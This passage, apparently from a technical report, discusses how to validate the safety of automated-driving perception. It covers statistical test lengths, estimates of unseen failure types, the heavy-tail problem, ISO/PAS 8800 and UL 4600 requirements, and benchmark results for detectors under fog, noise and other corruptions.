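One fix is to add a term for harm from all unlisted conditions. In the example, this leaves 30 injuries per billion hours for them. Showing by driving alone that their injury rate is below this would take 100 million hours, which is longer than the original test. Counting false brakings takes much less driving because they are more common than injuries. Suppose the highest values in the table also apply to unlisted conditions, so that a vehicle is close behind in 1 case in 5 and an injury follows in 1 of 50 of those. The car can then brake falsely for unlisted reasons at most once per 133,000 hours. About 400,000 hours without such an event would be enough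 to show this. The tankers would almost certainly show up in a test of that length, since they would be expected to cause eight false brakings.

The saving depends on two assumptions. The first is that the later factors hold for conditions nobody has identified. If an unlisted condition occurs only in dense traffic, with a vehicle always close behind, the test has to be five times longer. The second is that the developer can tell listed from unlisted causes. In 400,000 hours the car would also brake falsely about 14 times for the three reasons in the table, and an engineer would have to attribute each case correctly. The engineer could easily blame low sun for false braking in the evening that had an unlisted cause.

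ISO's Annex C uses a shorter formula of the same type. It starts from the hazardous behaviour and multiplies its rate by the factors for exposure, controllability and severity. Putze and colleagues object mainly that each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain, that the formula leaves out the sum over several behaviours, and that the annex takes the factors as "known from field data" although they can depend on the car. For example, a system that operates only behind another vehicle will meet more trucks than a human driver does. Their own version also needs evidence for every factor, and they leave how to obtain it to future work. A developer who gives a neural network a single failure rate for "low sun" also assumes that the rate is stable within that condition.

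Annex C contains another decomposition that avoids part of the problem with lists. A car can hit an overlooked object only if one is there, so the developer can use the presence of an object as the trigger. The rate of collisions is the rate of encounters multiplied by the chance of a miss per encounter. This trigger covers every miss by definition, including those caused by glare or an umbrella and those with no discernible cause. The developer can estimate the two factors in separate tests, each at 97.5% confidence for a combined 95%. The remaining difficulty is collecting a sample of encounters that contains the awkward cases as often as real traffic does.

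### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer can also use the failures already found to estimate the probability that the next failure will be of a new type. The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of failure types that have occurred exactly once by the total number of failures. If a car has had 1,000 failures and 90 types have occurred only once, the estimate is 90/1,000, or 9%.

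If one failure is removed at random from the record of 1,000, its type is missing from the other 999 exactly when that type occurs only once in the record, which is true of 90 failures. The next failure on the road should be in much the same position relative to the failures so far, so the chance that its type is new should be about 9%.

Combined with the test driving time, this estimate also gives a failure rate. If the 1,000 failures came from 10 million hours of driving, types not yet seen cause about 90 failures per 10 million hours. This rate would remain if the developer corrected every known type without introducing new errors. The estimate does not show how many unseen types there are or how severe they would be, and it applies only while the car and its surroundings stay the same.

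The estimate also depends on how the engineers define a type. If they split 30 types that had occurred twice into two types each, for instance by separating round signs from triangular ones, they would have 60 more types that had occurred once, and the estimate would rise from 9% to 15%. If they filed everything under "perception error", it would fall to zero. Engineers can justify how they sort failures when the causes are visible, but for failures without a recognisable cause, the sorting is arbitrary and so is the estimate.

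Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a related measure for machine learning in general. They estimate the total probability of states that appear fewer than a chosen number of times in the data, reasoning that one or two examples, like none, are too few to rely on. They tested the measure on recordings from body-worn motion sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, but not on driving. When they divided the motion data into more states, from 14 to 44 and then 78, the share of poorly covered states rose. With 78 states, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples, as in the hospital data.

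They present this agreement as a sign that the method is general, but it may be largely due to the small samples and fine categories. They also say they calculated the results by giving each state its observed share of the data. A state that never occurred has a share of zero, so the results leave out the probability of unseen states, which Good–Turing was meant to estimate. The dependence on how finely the data are sorted is the more useful finding for a carmaker, and it would presumably apply to scenario lists too.

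A discovery curve plots the number of different failure types found so far against the distance driven. It rises steeply at first and flattens as new types become rare. Its slope is the rate at which new types are still appearing, so the slope matters more than the total number found.

Betschinske and colleagues describe similar tools for scenarios. Hauer and colleagues developed a way to calculate the probability that a scenario type of a given frequency is still missing from a set of driving data, and de Gelder and colleagues proposed measures of how completely a data set covers driving activities. Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed threshold for sufficient coverage, and note that more data may never give complete coverage if the collection method leaves something out.

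### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman (2018) argued in a talk at a NASA workshop that the benefit of finding and fixing failures depends on how they are distributed across types. He assumed a car with one unsafe "surprise" per million miles and a test of a billion miles. If the surprises come from 100 types, each occurring once per 100 million miles, each type appears about ten times in the test, and with luck the developer fixes them all. If they come from 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, only 1% of the types appear in the test. Fixing those reduces the rate to one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

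The same contrast appears with a smaller test. Suppose car A has 1,000 failure types, each occurring once per million miles, and car B has 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Both cars fail once per 1,000 miles on average. The table shows how many different failure types a developer would expect to find in each car.

| Miles driven | Types found in car A | Types found in car B |
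|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95 | 100 |
| 1 million | 632 | 995 |
| 3 million | 950 | 2,955 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 9,516 |

After 100,000 miles the two discovery curves look the same. By 3 million miles the curve for car A has nearly flattened, while the curve for car B is still almost a straight line.

Now the developer fixes every type that appeared in the 10 million miles. For car A, the chance that the test missed a given type is e^(−10), so about 0.005% of the original failure rate remains, or one failure per 22 million miles. For car B, the chance is e^(−0.1), so about 90% remains. Car B still fails once per 1,100 miles after more than 9,500 corrections. Removing 90% of its failures this way would take about 230 million test miles.

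Car B has a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare events together carry a large share of the probability. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's post introducing his paper on the subject, concludes that such a distribution could make it impossible to make a car safe just by driving it and fixing each failure. Koopman did not claim to have measured such a distribution, and in the talk, the title of the slide on the heavy tail of the real world has a question mark.

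A developer could use the Good–Turing estimate to distinguish the two cars. Each has about 10,000 failures in the test. Practically no failure type occurs only once in car A, but about 9,050 do in car B, so an estimated 90% of car B's failure rate comes from types not yet seen. The developer can therefore estimate whether the tail is heavy, provided that the engineers can sort the failures into types.

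The argument does not affect the Poisson test. If a finished car drives 30 million hours without a dangerous event, the bound on its rate of such events holds whether the remaining risk comes from ten causes or ten million. A heavy tail makes it harder to build a car that can pass the test, and it undermines any argument based on a list of corrected conditions.

Another reply is that engineers can fix several cases at once. Koopman himself suggested generalising from observed events to classes of unusual situations. Suppose the types in car B form 10,000 families of ten, and correcting one member corrects its whole family. The developer then meets each family once per 10 million miles on average, and the share of the failure rate that remains after the test is 37% instead of 90%. This works only if the failures have something in common that an engineer or a training procedure can address.

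Koopman's 2026 *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* restated his position in terms close to those of Clause 11. He writes that the question was always whether developers can catch enough of the rare cases to accept the remaining risk, not whether they can catch them all. He thinks catching enough is "easily a decade away", if developers can get there at all. In the meantime, companies have turned to remote human assistants. He also questions the assumption that a failure, once found, can be fixed, and cites a news report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that such corrections are harder in systems trained as a single network from sensor to steering, though he calls this speculation.

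### Proposals for shorter tests

In a study funded by the supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the driving needed for a statistical argument. Besides the decompositions and changes of statistical method already described, these include using redundant sensors, choosing difficult routes, extrapolating from near misses and replacing driving with selected scenarios. They concluded that every approach has gaps or substantial weaknesses and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. They call their ratings of the approaches subjective.

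A developer can deliberately test on difficult routes, where failures are likely, and correct for this afterwards. If the test fleet spends ten times the share of its driving time at dusk that ordinary cars do, each failure at dusk counts as a tenth of a failure. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Researchers have used it in simulation, but Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had applied it to road tests. Like searching recordings for a rare condition, the method helps only with conditions that somebody already suspects.

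Extreme value analysis estimates the rate of dangerous events from near misses. The developer measures how close the car comes to such an event in each situation, for instance by the smallest distance to another road user, and fits a curve to the most extreme values. Extending the curve gives an estimate of how often the distance would reach zero. Åsljung and colleagues applied this to ordinary driving and, with far fewer miles than the Poisson test needs, obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics. Their results varied considerably with the measure of closeness they chose. The method also assumes that dangerous events are the extreme end of something that varies gradually. That is plausible for following distances, but less so for a detector that reports a nonexistent vehicle in one image after thousands of unremarkable ones.

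Scenario-based tests also rely on the car behaving similarly at speeds, distances and light levels between those tested. Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that this is not always the case, and a survey that found no method for ensuring it.

They expect developers to remain partly dependent on road tests even if these problems are solved, because the scenarios, and the evidence that they are complete enough, come from recorded driving. How much driving is enough remains unsettled. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which covers automated driving systems. The draft suggests that cars that drive themselves but can ask a human to take over need about as much test driving as current systems that a driver supervises constantly. Applying the supervised systems' calculation to higher levels of automation would give a test distance too long to drive. A developer who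 follows the draft will therefore need other evidence for much of the claim.

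## What do ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 ask for?

Test driving cannot provide all the evidence that a vehicle is safe, so some of it has to come from the perception network itself. ISO 21448 covers machine learning in part of an annex, and ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 go further. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to the parts of a vehicle that use artificial intelligence. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers whole vehicles that drive without human supervision. Neither document sets a performance figure that a network has to reach.

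ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a "publicly available specification", which ISO approves under different rules from a full international standard. It applies to any "item or element that utilises one or more AI models", according to the definition reproduced in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025). That includes systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. Developers analyse hazards and risks under the vehicle-level standards, so they already have safety requirements when they start applying ISO/PAS 8800.

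### Inside the network

In ISO 21448 the camera's detector is a single element with a weakness and a wrong output. ISO/PAS 8800 continues the chain inwards, to the reason the network has the weakness. Clause 6.7 contains a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a post by a company that sells training on the specification, gives the example of an animal missing from the training data. With a deer as the animal, the chain runs as follows:

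1. The specification omits animals, so the developers collect and label no images of them. This is the root cause.
2. The trained network has no animal class. This functional insufficiency has no effect while the road is clear of animals.
3. A deer steps onto the road. Its presence is the triggering condition.
4. The network overlooks the deer or mistakes it for something else, which is an AI error.
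5. Nothing else in the AI system corrects the error, so the output that reaches the driving software has no deer in it. This is the output insufficiency, and the car may drive on.

UL Solutions classifies the weakness as an insufficiency of specification. If the specification had included deer but the training set had contained only ten of them, the car might have hit the same deer because of a performance insufficiency. The developers would then have needed more images of deer, but in this case they first have to add deer to the specification.

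An engineer could have named every link in this chain beforehand. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) connects causes, weaknesses, errors and countermeasures for a pedestrian detector, but it also allows for broader causes, such as a difference between the training data and conditions on the road. An engineer can cite a cause like that for almost any failure, so it may explain a failure afterwards but gives little help in predicting which image will cause the next one.

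### Requirements for a stop-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a road-sign detector. Richard Hawkins, of the University of York, wrote the example for the British standards body BSI and sits on the BSI committee that mirrors ISO's. He reproduces many of the specification's requirements, but the numbers are his own.

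The developer starts by defining the input space, meaning all the inputs the network should handle, and refines this definition as the work proceeds. Hawkins divides it into a semantic part, which describes the world in front of the camera as an ODD, and a syntactic part, which describes the data, such as the size and resolution of the images. A preprocessing step can reject images that are too dark or too noisy, and the vehicle can then go into a safe state, but the developer has to know how much noise is too much. Two photographs of the same sign with slightly different noise could both be in the input space, and the definition doesn't help if the network reads only one of them correctly.

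The developer then has to limit the wrong outputs. ISO requires developers to trace each refined requirement either to a source such as a vehicle safety requirement or a critical scenario, or to the factors and root causes behind insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Hawkins begins with the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, considers the braking distance and the camera's frame rate, and arrives at three requirements:

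- The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which there is one within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the network must not report one in more than 1% of frames. (Hawkins's wording is less clear, but this seems to be what he means.)
- The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

Hawkins does not give the permitted number of missed signs or show how it leads to 95%. The link is not simple, because it depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose the car approaches at 15 metres per second and the camera takes 10 frames per second, so the network receives about 53 frames of the sign from within 80 metres. If it fails in a random 5% of frames, it misses two or three of them and the car still stops. If it instead fails in every frame for 1 sign in 20, perhaps because those signs are faded, it also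 achieves 95%, but the car drives past those signs. The example requirement in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* applies to each pedestrian within any sequence of N images, so a network that fails in this way is much less likely to pass. The limit on false reports has a similar difficulty. One false frame in 100 is one every ten seconds, so the driving software has to wait for several detections before it acts.

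Hawkins combines the three requirements into a single one, that the network reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps sufficiently with the true one. A less cautious detector finds a larger share of the real signs (its recall), but usually a smaller share of its detections are correct (its precision). Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, with 1 as a perfect score, and mean average precision is usually the mean of this score over several classes of object.

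A detector can have an average precision of 0.90 and still fail the first requirement, a detection rate of at least 95%. For example, it might find 90% of the signs with no false reports and never find the other 10% at any setting. Hawkins says the developer must justify the threshold against all three requirements, but the check he describes concerns only the position.

### Gaps in the data

ISO requires developers to analyse their datasets for insufficiencies that could violate a safety requirement, and to specify countermeasures. Hawkins first lists the conditions under which the detector must keep its score of 0.90: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. He then asks for images of every viable combination.

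That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, some of them impossible. Hawkins has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, an average of about 1,200 per class, and sets a fifth of them aside for internal tests. Unless a large share of the combinations is impossible, the images could not cover them all for every class, even if each image in a class showed a different one. Hawkins calls the list simplified, and each further condition with three levels would triple the number of combinations.

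His analysis finds too few images with heavy rain. He fills the gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and has random samples of the generated images checked for relevance and accuracy. If people do the checking, they can judge whether the rain looks right, but a network may respond to image features that people do not notice. Rain that convinces a reviewer may therefore still differ from real rain in ways that affect the detector.

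The images also come from Germany, where traffic drives on the right, although the car is meant for British roads. Hawkins removes signs that Britain does not use and finds the two cameras comparable, but he does not consider which side of the road the signs stand on. A developer who checks the data only against a list can miss this kind of gap.

Likewise, if the developers compared their data with a specification that omitted animals, they would not notice that deer were missing. Someone would have to question the specification itself, for instance after reading accident reports.

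### Testing the component

Under ISO/PAS 8800, each test case for an AI component needs a pass/fail criterion, which the developer chooses. ISO tells developers to derive the test cases with an appropriate combination of methods from ISO 26262. They can analyse the requirements, test boundary values, guess errors from experience, or divide inputs into equivalence classes.

An equivalence class is a group of inputs that the software should treat alike, so a few tests can stand for the whole group. A tester can read the boundaries between groups from the code of conventional software, but not from a network's weights. "Stop sign in light rain" is one group to a person, but the network may detect one sign in the group and miss another that looks almost the same. Boundary-value testing has the same weakness because the tester knows where the ODD ends but not where the network's behaviour changes.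 Guessing errors from experience can only add tests for failures that somebody already suspects.

People outside the development team assemble the verification data for the stop-sign detector. They include extra images at the extremes of each condition and, on experts' advice, combinations that are hard for human drivers or earlier systems, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Hawkins tests the model on images with increasing artificial haze using DeepCert, a method that provides both test results and formal verification. The model keeps its average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

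Hawkins does not convert the 0.5 into a visibility distance or relate it to his four levels of fog, so it is unclear whether the model meets its requirement in heavy fog. He also wants the detector to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but gives no human result for comparison. If the model falls short, the options he mentions include further design and data measures, or an agreement that the car will operate only up to a certain level of fog. ISO requires the developer to report such limits to the team responsible for the surrounding system. A network test can thus identify a triggering condition for ISO 21448, here fog above a certain density.

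This works well for graded failure, but average precision can hide erratic failure. If the detector missed a different 5% of the signs at each level of haze, average precision could stay above 0.90 throughout. The developer would have to track individual signs across the levels to notice that the missed signs keep changing.

### What ISO says about robustness

None of the requirements that Hawkins reproduces contains the word "robustness", though his example does not cover the whole specification. The closest is a requirement for evidence giving "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". An informative annex gives guidance on robustness. In ISO's August 2024 draft, Annex G has headings on robust learning, data augmentation and "out of distribution" data, meaning inputs unlike those used in training.

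ISO also refers developers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, on the robustness of neural networks. The second part of that series covers formal methods for checking that a network keeps its performance under local variations. A draft of the third part describes statistical methods as a complement that can explore the variations more widely. These documents may help a developer measure robustness, but the developer still has to choose and justify the disturbances, their range, the metric and the threshold.

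ISO/PAS 8800 sets no robustness figure. ISO says it cannot specify in detail what would make the residual risk acceptably low because applications vary and the technology changes quickly. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), for example, applies the specification to a network that estimates a battery's remaining charge, for which a limit on haze would be irrelevant. But the variety of applications does not explain why there are no figures for a narrower class of systems, such as those that detect stop signs. According to its scope statement, the document concentrates on machine learning but not on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, which most camera systems use.

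*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, 2026) compares which limitations of deep networks each standard covers. Its table marks ISO/PAS 8800 as covering generalisation and efficiency but not explainability. However, the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has headings on interpretable features and on saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced the output. The table shows only whether a standard covers a topic, and a developer would also need to know what evidence to produce.

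### Building the assurance argument

The developer brings the results together in an assurance argument, which is similar to a safety case but limited to the AI system. Annex B of ISO/PAS 8800 gives an example structure. The August 2024 draft describes it as a pattern for supervised machine learning, in which the network learns from labelled examples. Headings in the draft also mention "assurance claim points", which are points in the argument where the developer gives reasons for trusting an assumption, a reasoning step or a piece of evidence.

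Hawkins builds the argument for the stop-sign detector in five fragments, adding one after each main stage of the work. Suppose the argument claims that the detector is robust in fog and uses the haze test as evidence. At a claim point on the evidence, the developer would explain why artificial haze is a good enough substitute for real fog. At a claim point on the reasoning, the developer would explain why testing six conditions is enough. This second explanation addresses whether the list of conditions is complete, and ISO leaves the developer to decide what the explanation contains.

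### The safety case in UL 4600

UL 4600, published by the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories (2020), starts with the whole vehicle. It requires developers to write a safety case covering subjects such as risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the validation of the automated functions. The standard is goal-based, so developers must support certain claims but can choose how. For example, they must keep a log of hazards but may use any reasonable method to find them. The standard does not prescribe a development process or technology.

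Each clause in UL 4600 is a requirement followed by "prompt elements", points for the developer to consider. The prompt elements differ in force, and some are only "highly recommended". Clause 1.6, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and the prompt lists as non-exhaustive. Design teams are expected to add items relevant to their own vehicle and operational design domain (ODD).

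The scope statement includes some unusual situations, such as several injured people at the exits of a building calling driverless taxis to take them to urgent medical care. A developer can exclude unstructured environments like this only by doing so explicitly in the safety case. The scope also covers inaccurate, incomplete or misleading sensor data, biased training data and imprecise simulation models. A prompt about animals could have prevented the developers' omission in the deer example. Nobody can write a prompt for a failure whose cause they can't describe, but the clause on misleading sensor data at least requires the developer to consider that the network may be wrong.

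UL 4600's perception requirements are easiest to see in the December 2019 voting draft, which Underwriters Laboratories released free of charge. The draft's archive record, Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), describes the vast majority of it as identical to the first edition. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) summarises the draft's sections 8.3 to 8.5, on sensing, perception and machine learning. To support the claim that perception performs acceptably, the developer must report at least the rates of missed and false objects, and can add "other relevant metrics". Average precision alone would therefore not be enough for the stop-sign detector in the earlier example. Reporting the two rates would show that it misses 10% of the signs.

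The draft prescribes no perception tests and, like the published standard, sets no pass/fail criteria. Its exact wording may be out of date, as the second edition of March 2022 changed the requirements for sensors and object tracking (Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022)).

The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. According to Koopman and Widen, under UL 4600 a vehicle is safe if the risk left after mitigation is acceptable, meaning that it fits the overall level set in the safety case. They acknowledge that this gives developers latitude to define "safe".

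UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle instead of judging each on its own, which can change whether the vehicle is found acceptable. Suppose the developer allows one injury per 10 million hours, and the hazard log contains 200 hazards that each cause one injury per billion hours. Each hazard is a hundred times below the limit, but the total is two injuries per 10 million hours, twice what is allowed. As with the formula of Putze and colleagues, the sum can only include hazards that somebody has recorded.

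In the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman explains that the developer needs an independent assessor, who can work for the same company. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable rather than measuring the perception system again, so a well-organised case could presumably pass even if its test images were poorly chosen. UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* (2023) adds that the developer has to argue for a robust mix of analysis, simulation and testing, which gives the assessor a reason to ask about the images.

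### How the three documents compare

| | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must list | Potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, with an estimate of whether the system's response to them is acceptable | The input space, known insufficiencies and where in the input space they occur, and gaps in the datasets | Hazards, in a log, and a treatment of the relevant prompt elements |
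| How the developer argues completeness | By testing known scenarios and showing that the risk from unknown ones meets the acceptance criteria | By a project-specific assurance argument, with tests that adequately cover the requirements within the specified input space | By a safety case, helped by prompt lists that are not exhaustive |
| Small changes in the input | ISO names "sensor input variations" as a source of danger | The developer sets the ranges and thresholds; ISO gives no figure | The scope covers inaccurate or misleading sensor data; there are no pass/fail criteria |
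| Who judges the argument | Reviewers, whose findings lead to a recommendation on release | Clause 8.7 deals with evaluating the argument | The developer, and an independent assessor who may work for the same company |

The documents can be used together. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for higher levels of automation and draws on UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap. For the stop-sign detector, a developer could use ISO/PAS 8800 to produce the evidence on the network, ISO 21448 to connect it with the car's behaviour, and UL 4600 to organise the safety argument.

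### Criticism and replies

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that the acceptable risk for the vehicle has already been converted into error rates and other targets for the AI component. This has not happened for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. ISO would presumably answer that hazard and risk analysis belongs to other standards, but the objection is that those standards do not supply the targets either. The BSI example illustrates the problem, because Hawkins moves from an unstated number of missed signs to 95% of frames without showing the calculation.

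*What's Really Different with AI?* also objects that ISO/PAS 8800 takes the system-level analysis and requirements as given, and that defining the input space is not unique to AI. This is fair, since the designer of a conventional radar filter also has to state the conditions in which it should work. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* likewise finds that its statistical methods largely apply with or without machine learning, though machine learning requires extra care over problems such as overfitting, where a network does well on its training data and badly elsewhere. A developer could reply that defining the input space matters more for a network because there is no readable rule to fall back on when the definition leaves something out.

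UL 4600 attracted complaints about its length. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman replied that "you only have to do the stuff that matters" and that the prompts are there so that nothing important gets missed. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, said that nobody could pick up the standard and design a vehicle to it, but he valued it for making companies structure their safety arguments. Both replies are reasonable for a list of reminders, but neither addresses the worry that two companies could follow the standard, define "safe" differently and each write a convincing case.

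Another criticism, made in *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019, revised after UL 4600 came out), is that the standard emphasises conformance to ISO 26262 but maps only some of its clauses, on change management and hardware development. Underwriters Laboratories, however, says developers may use ISO 26262 and other standards but do not have to. *Standardisation for Autonomous Train Control* examines whether an automated train could, and should, be certified under UL 4600. It recommends strictly separating the conventional control systems, which existing standards can cover, from the AI-based ones, which need something new. In a car built this way, fewer parts would need a new kind of safety argument, but the perception network would still be one of them.

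### Editions and a possible legal role

The latest editions appear to be the December 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 and the third edition of UL 4600. ISO still listed the December 2024 edition in June 2026, and the entry in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* had the same scope text in September. UL Standards & Engagement announced the third edition of UL 4600, which extended the standard to driverless trucks, on 17 March 2023 in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). GlobalSpec and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) both listed it as the most recent edition in June 2026.

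Safety cases may soon matter more in American law. A bill called the BUILD America 250 Act would require makers of driverless trucks in interstate commerce to have a safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one without an automated driving system. UL Standards & Engagement promotes UL 4600 as a way to write one. The bill would set how safe the truck has to be, which UL 4600 leaves to the developer. The developer would still have to decide which perception failures to look for and how much testing is enough.

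## How much do weather, noise and small pose changes disturb perception networks?

Researchers usually test perception networks separately from the vehicle, by running them on altered camera images or lidar scans and comparing the output with human labels. These tests have exposed two kinds of failure. In a graded failure, the network gets steadily worse as an identifiable condition, such as fog, becomes more severe. In an erratic failure, the output changes between two nearly identical inputs, and a person who saw both could not explain why. There is extensive evidence of graded failure in driving detectors. The evidence of erratic failure is thinner, and much of it comes from networks built for other tasks.

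### How a corruption benchmark works

A corruption changes the sensor data but not the scene, so the original labels for cars and pedestrians still apply. Researchers use software to add noise, blur or fog at several strengths to a labelled dataset, then test a network trained only on the original images. Any fall in its score must come from the corruption.

Researchers could record real bad weather instead of simulating it, but that is expensive. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, add that existing recordings of bad weather come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the training data, so it is hard to separate the effect of the weather from the effects of those differences. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) gives similar reasons for adding simulated corruptions to nuScenes, a large and widely used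 driving dataset.

An early benchmark for object detection came from Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They adapted 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for image classification. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each has five severity levels, so there are 75 corrupted versions of every test image. The main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC):

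mPC = (1/N_c) × Σ_c [ (1/N_s) × Σ_s P(c,s) ]

Here P(c,s) is the network's score on images with corruption c at severity s, N_c is the number of corruption types (15) and N_s the number of severity levels (5). The researchers average over the severities of each corruption and then over the corruptions. Dividing by the score on clean images gives the relative performance under corruption (rPC):

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

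Michaelis and colleagues tested the detector Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Its average precision (AP) was 36.4 out of 100 on clean images and 12.2 under corruption, so it kept about a third of its performance. (The clean score looks low partly because this version of AP also requires very exact boxes.) Dong and colleagues use the same kind of average but report the loss as a relative corruption error (RCE) of (AP_clean − AP_cor)/AP_clean, where AP_cor is the average AP under corruption. For Faster R-CNN, the RCE would be 66.5%.

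The severity levels are usually just steps on a scale. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* that the levels in Dong's benchmark are not directly calibrated to physical quantities such as snowfall or visibility. A developer who learns that a detector handles snow at level 3 therefore can't convert this result into a limit for the ODD.

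### Fog, noise and blur in camera images

Fog is an exception because one set of simulated images uses physical units. Sakaridis and colleagues added fog to the Cityscapes images and set its density by an attenuation coefficient β. Through d metres of fog, an object's contrast falls to e^(−βd) of its original value. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/β. The table shows the average precision that Michaelis and colleagues measured for Faster R-CNN, with the visibility calculated from β.

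| β per metre | Visibility | Normal training | Training with added stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fog | – | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 25.1 | 29.9 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 18.7 | 26.2 |

The score falls with each step. A developer who needed a score of at least 25 could limit the normally trained detector to fog with a visibility of 300 metres or more. The last column is for a detector that was also trained on copies of the training images in the style of random paintings. This is meant to make the network rely less on texture, and it barely lowers the score on clean images. In the densest fog, this detector keeps 72% of its clean score, compared with 51% for the normally trained one.

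How much a corruption changes an image's pixels is a poor predictor of how much it harms a detector's performance. Across 15 corruptions, Michaelis and colleagues found that the detector tended, if anything, to do slightly better under larger pixel changes (a correlation of 0.45). Impulse noise has a drastic effect although it changes only a few pixels, while fog and brightness change every pixel but leave the local structure of the image intact.

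A network's score also depends on how researchers simulate the corruption. Kamann and Rother, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested networks that assign each pixel to a class such as road or person, and scored the overlap between the predicted and true areas, again out of 100. One network scored 78.6 on clean Cityscapes images, 60.4 under ordinary simulated blur, and 76.4 under blur calculated from the optics of real lenses. It scored 14.9 under evenly distributed noise and 50.2 under a noise model that, like a real camera, adds more noise to dark areas. The strengths of these corruptions are not matched, so the differences do not show that realistic corruptions are harmless, but they do show that a score for "noise" or "blur" means little without a description of how it was simulated.

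Kamann and Rother found that networks that scored higher on clean images were often more robust too, but with exceptions. The network with the best clean score, 80.9, averaged only 2.6 under impulse noise, and that average covers just the three mildest noise levels.

### Three-dimensional detection by type of sensor

A driving system also has to know how far away objects are, so three-dimensional detectors estimate each object's position, size and heading from cameras, lidar or both. Dong and colleagues designed 27 corruptions for such detectors and applied them to the three main driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. Besides weather and sensor noise, the corruptions include fast-moving objects, distorted objects, and misaligned camera and lidar data. They tested 11 detectors on the corrupted KITTI data, 10 on nuScenes and 3 on Waymo. They had to train the Waymo detectors themselves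 because the dataset's licence prevents trained models from being made public.

The table compares three of the nuScenes results with three from Song and colleagues, who tested camera-only, lidar-only and combined versions of a new detector. The scores are mean average precision out of 100, over ten object categories.

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Fog | Average under corruption | Share kept |
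|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer (Dong and colleagues) | cameras | 41.7 | 5.7 | 32.8 | 22.8 | 55% |
| CenterPoint (Dong and colleagues) | lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 84% |
| BEVFusion (Dong and colleagues) | both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 54.1 | 61.0 | 89% |
| RoboDistill (Song and colleagues) | cameras | 53.3 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 50.3 | 94% |
| RoboDistill (Song and colleagues) | lidar | 65.1 | 65.0 | 63.9 | 62.1 | 95% |
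| RoboDistill (Song and colleagues) | both | 70.5 | 69.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 93% |

The averages for RoboDistill are unweighted means of the scores Song and colleagues report for each corruption. They cover 12 corruptions for camera-only detectors, 21 for lidar-only detectors and all 27 for detectors that combine both, so they are only roughly comparable between sensor types.

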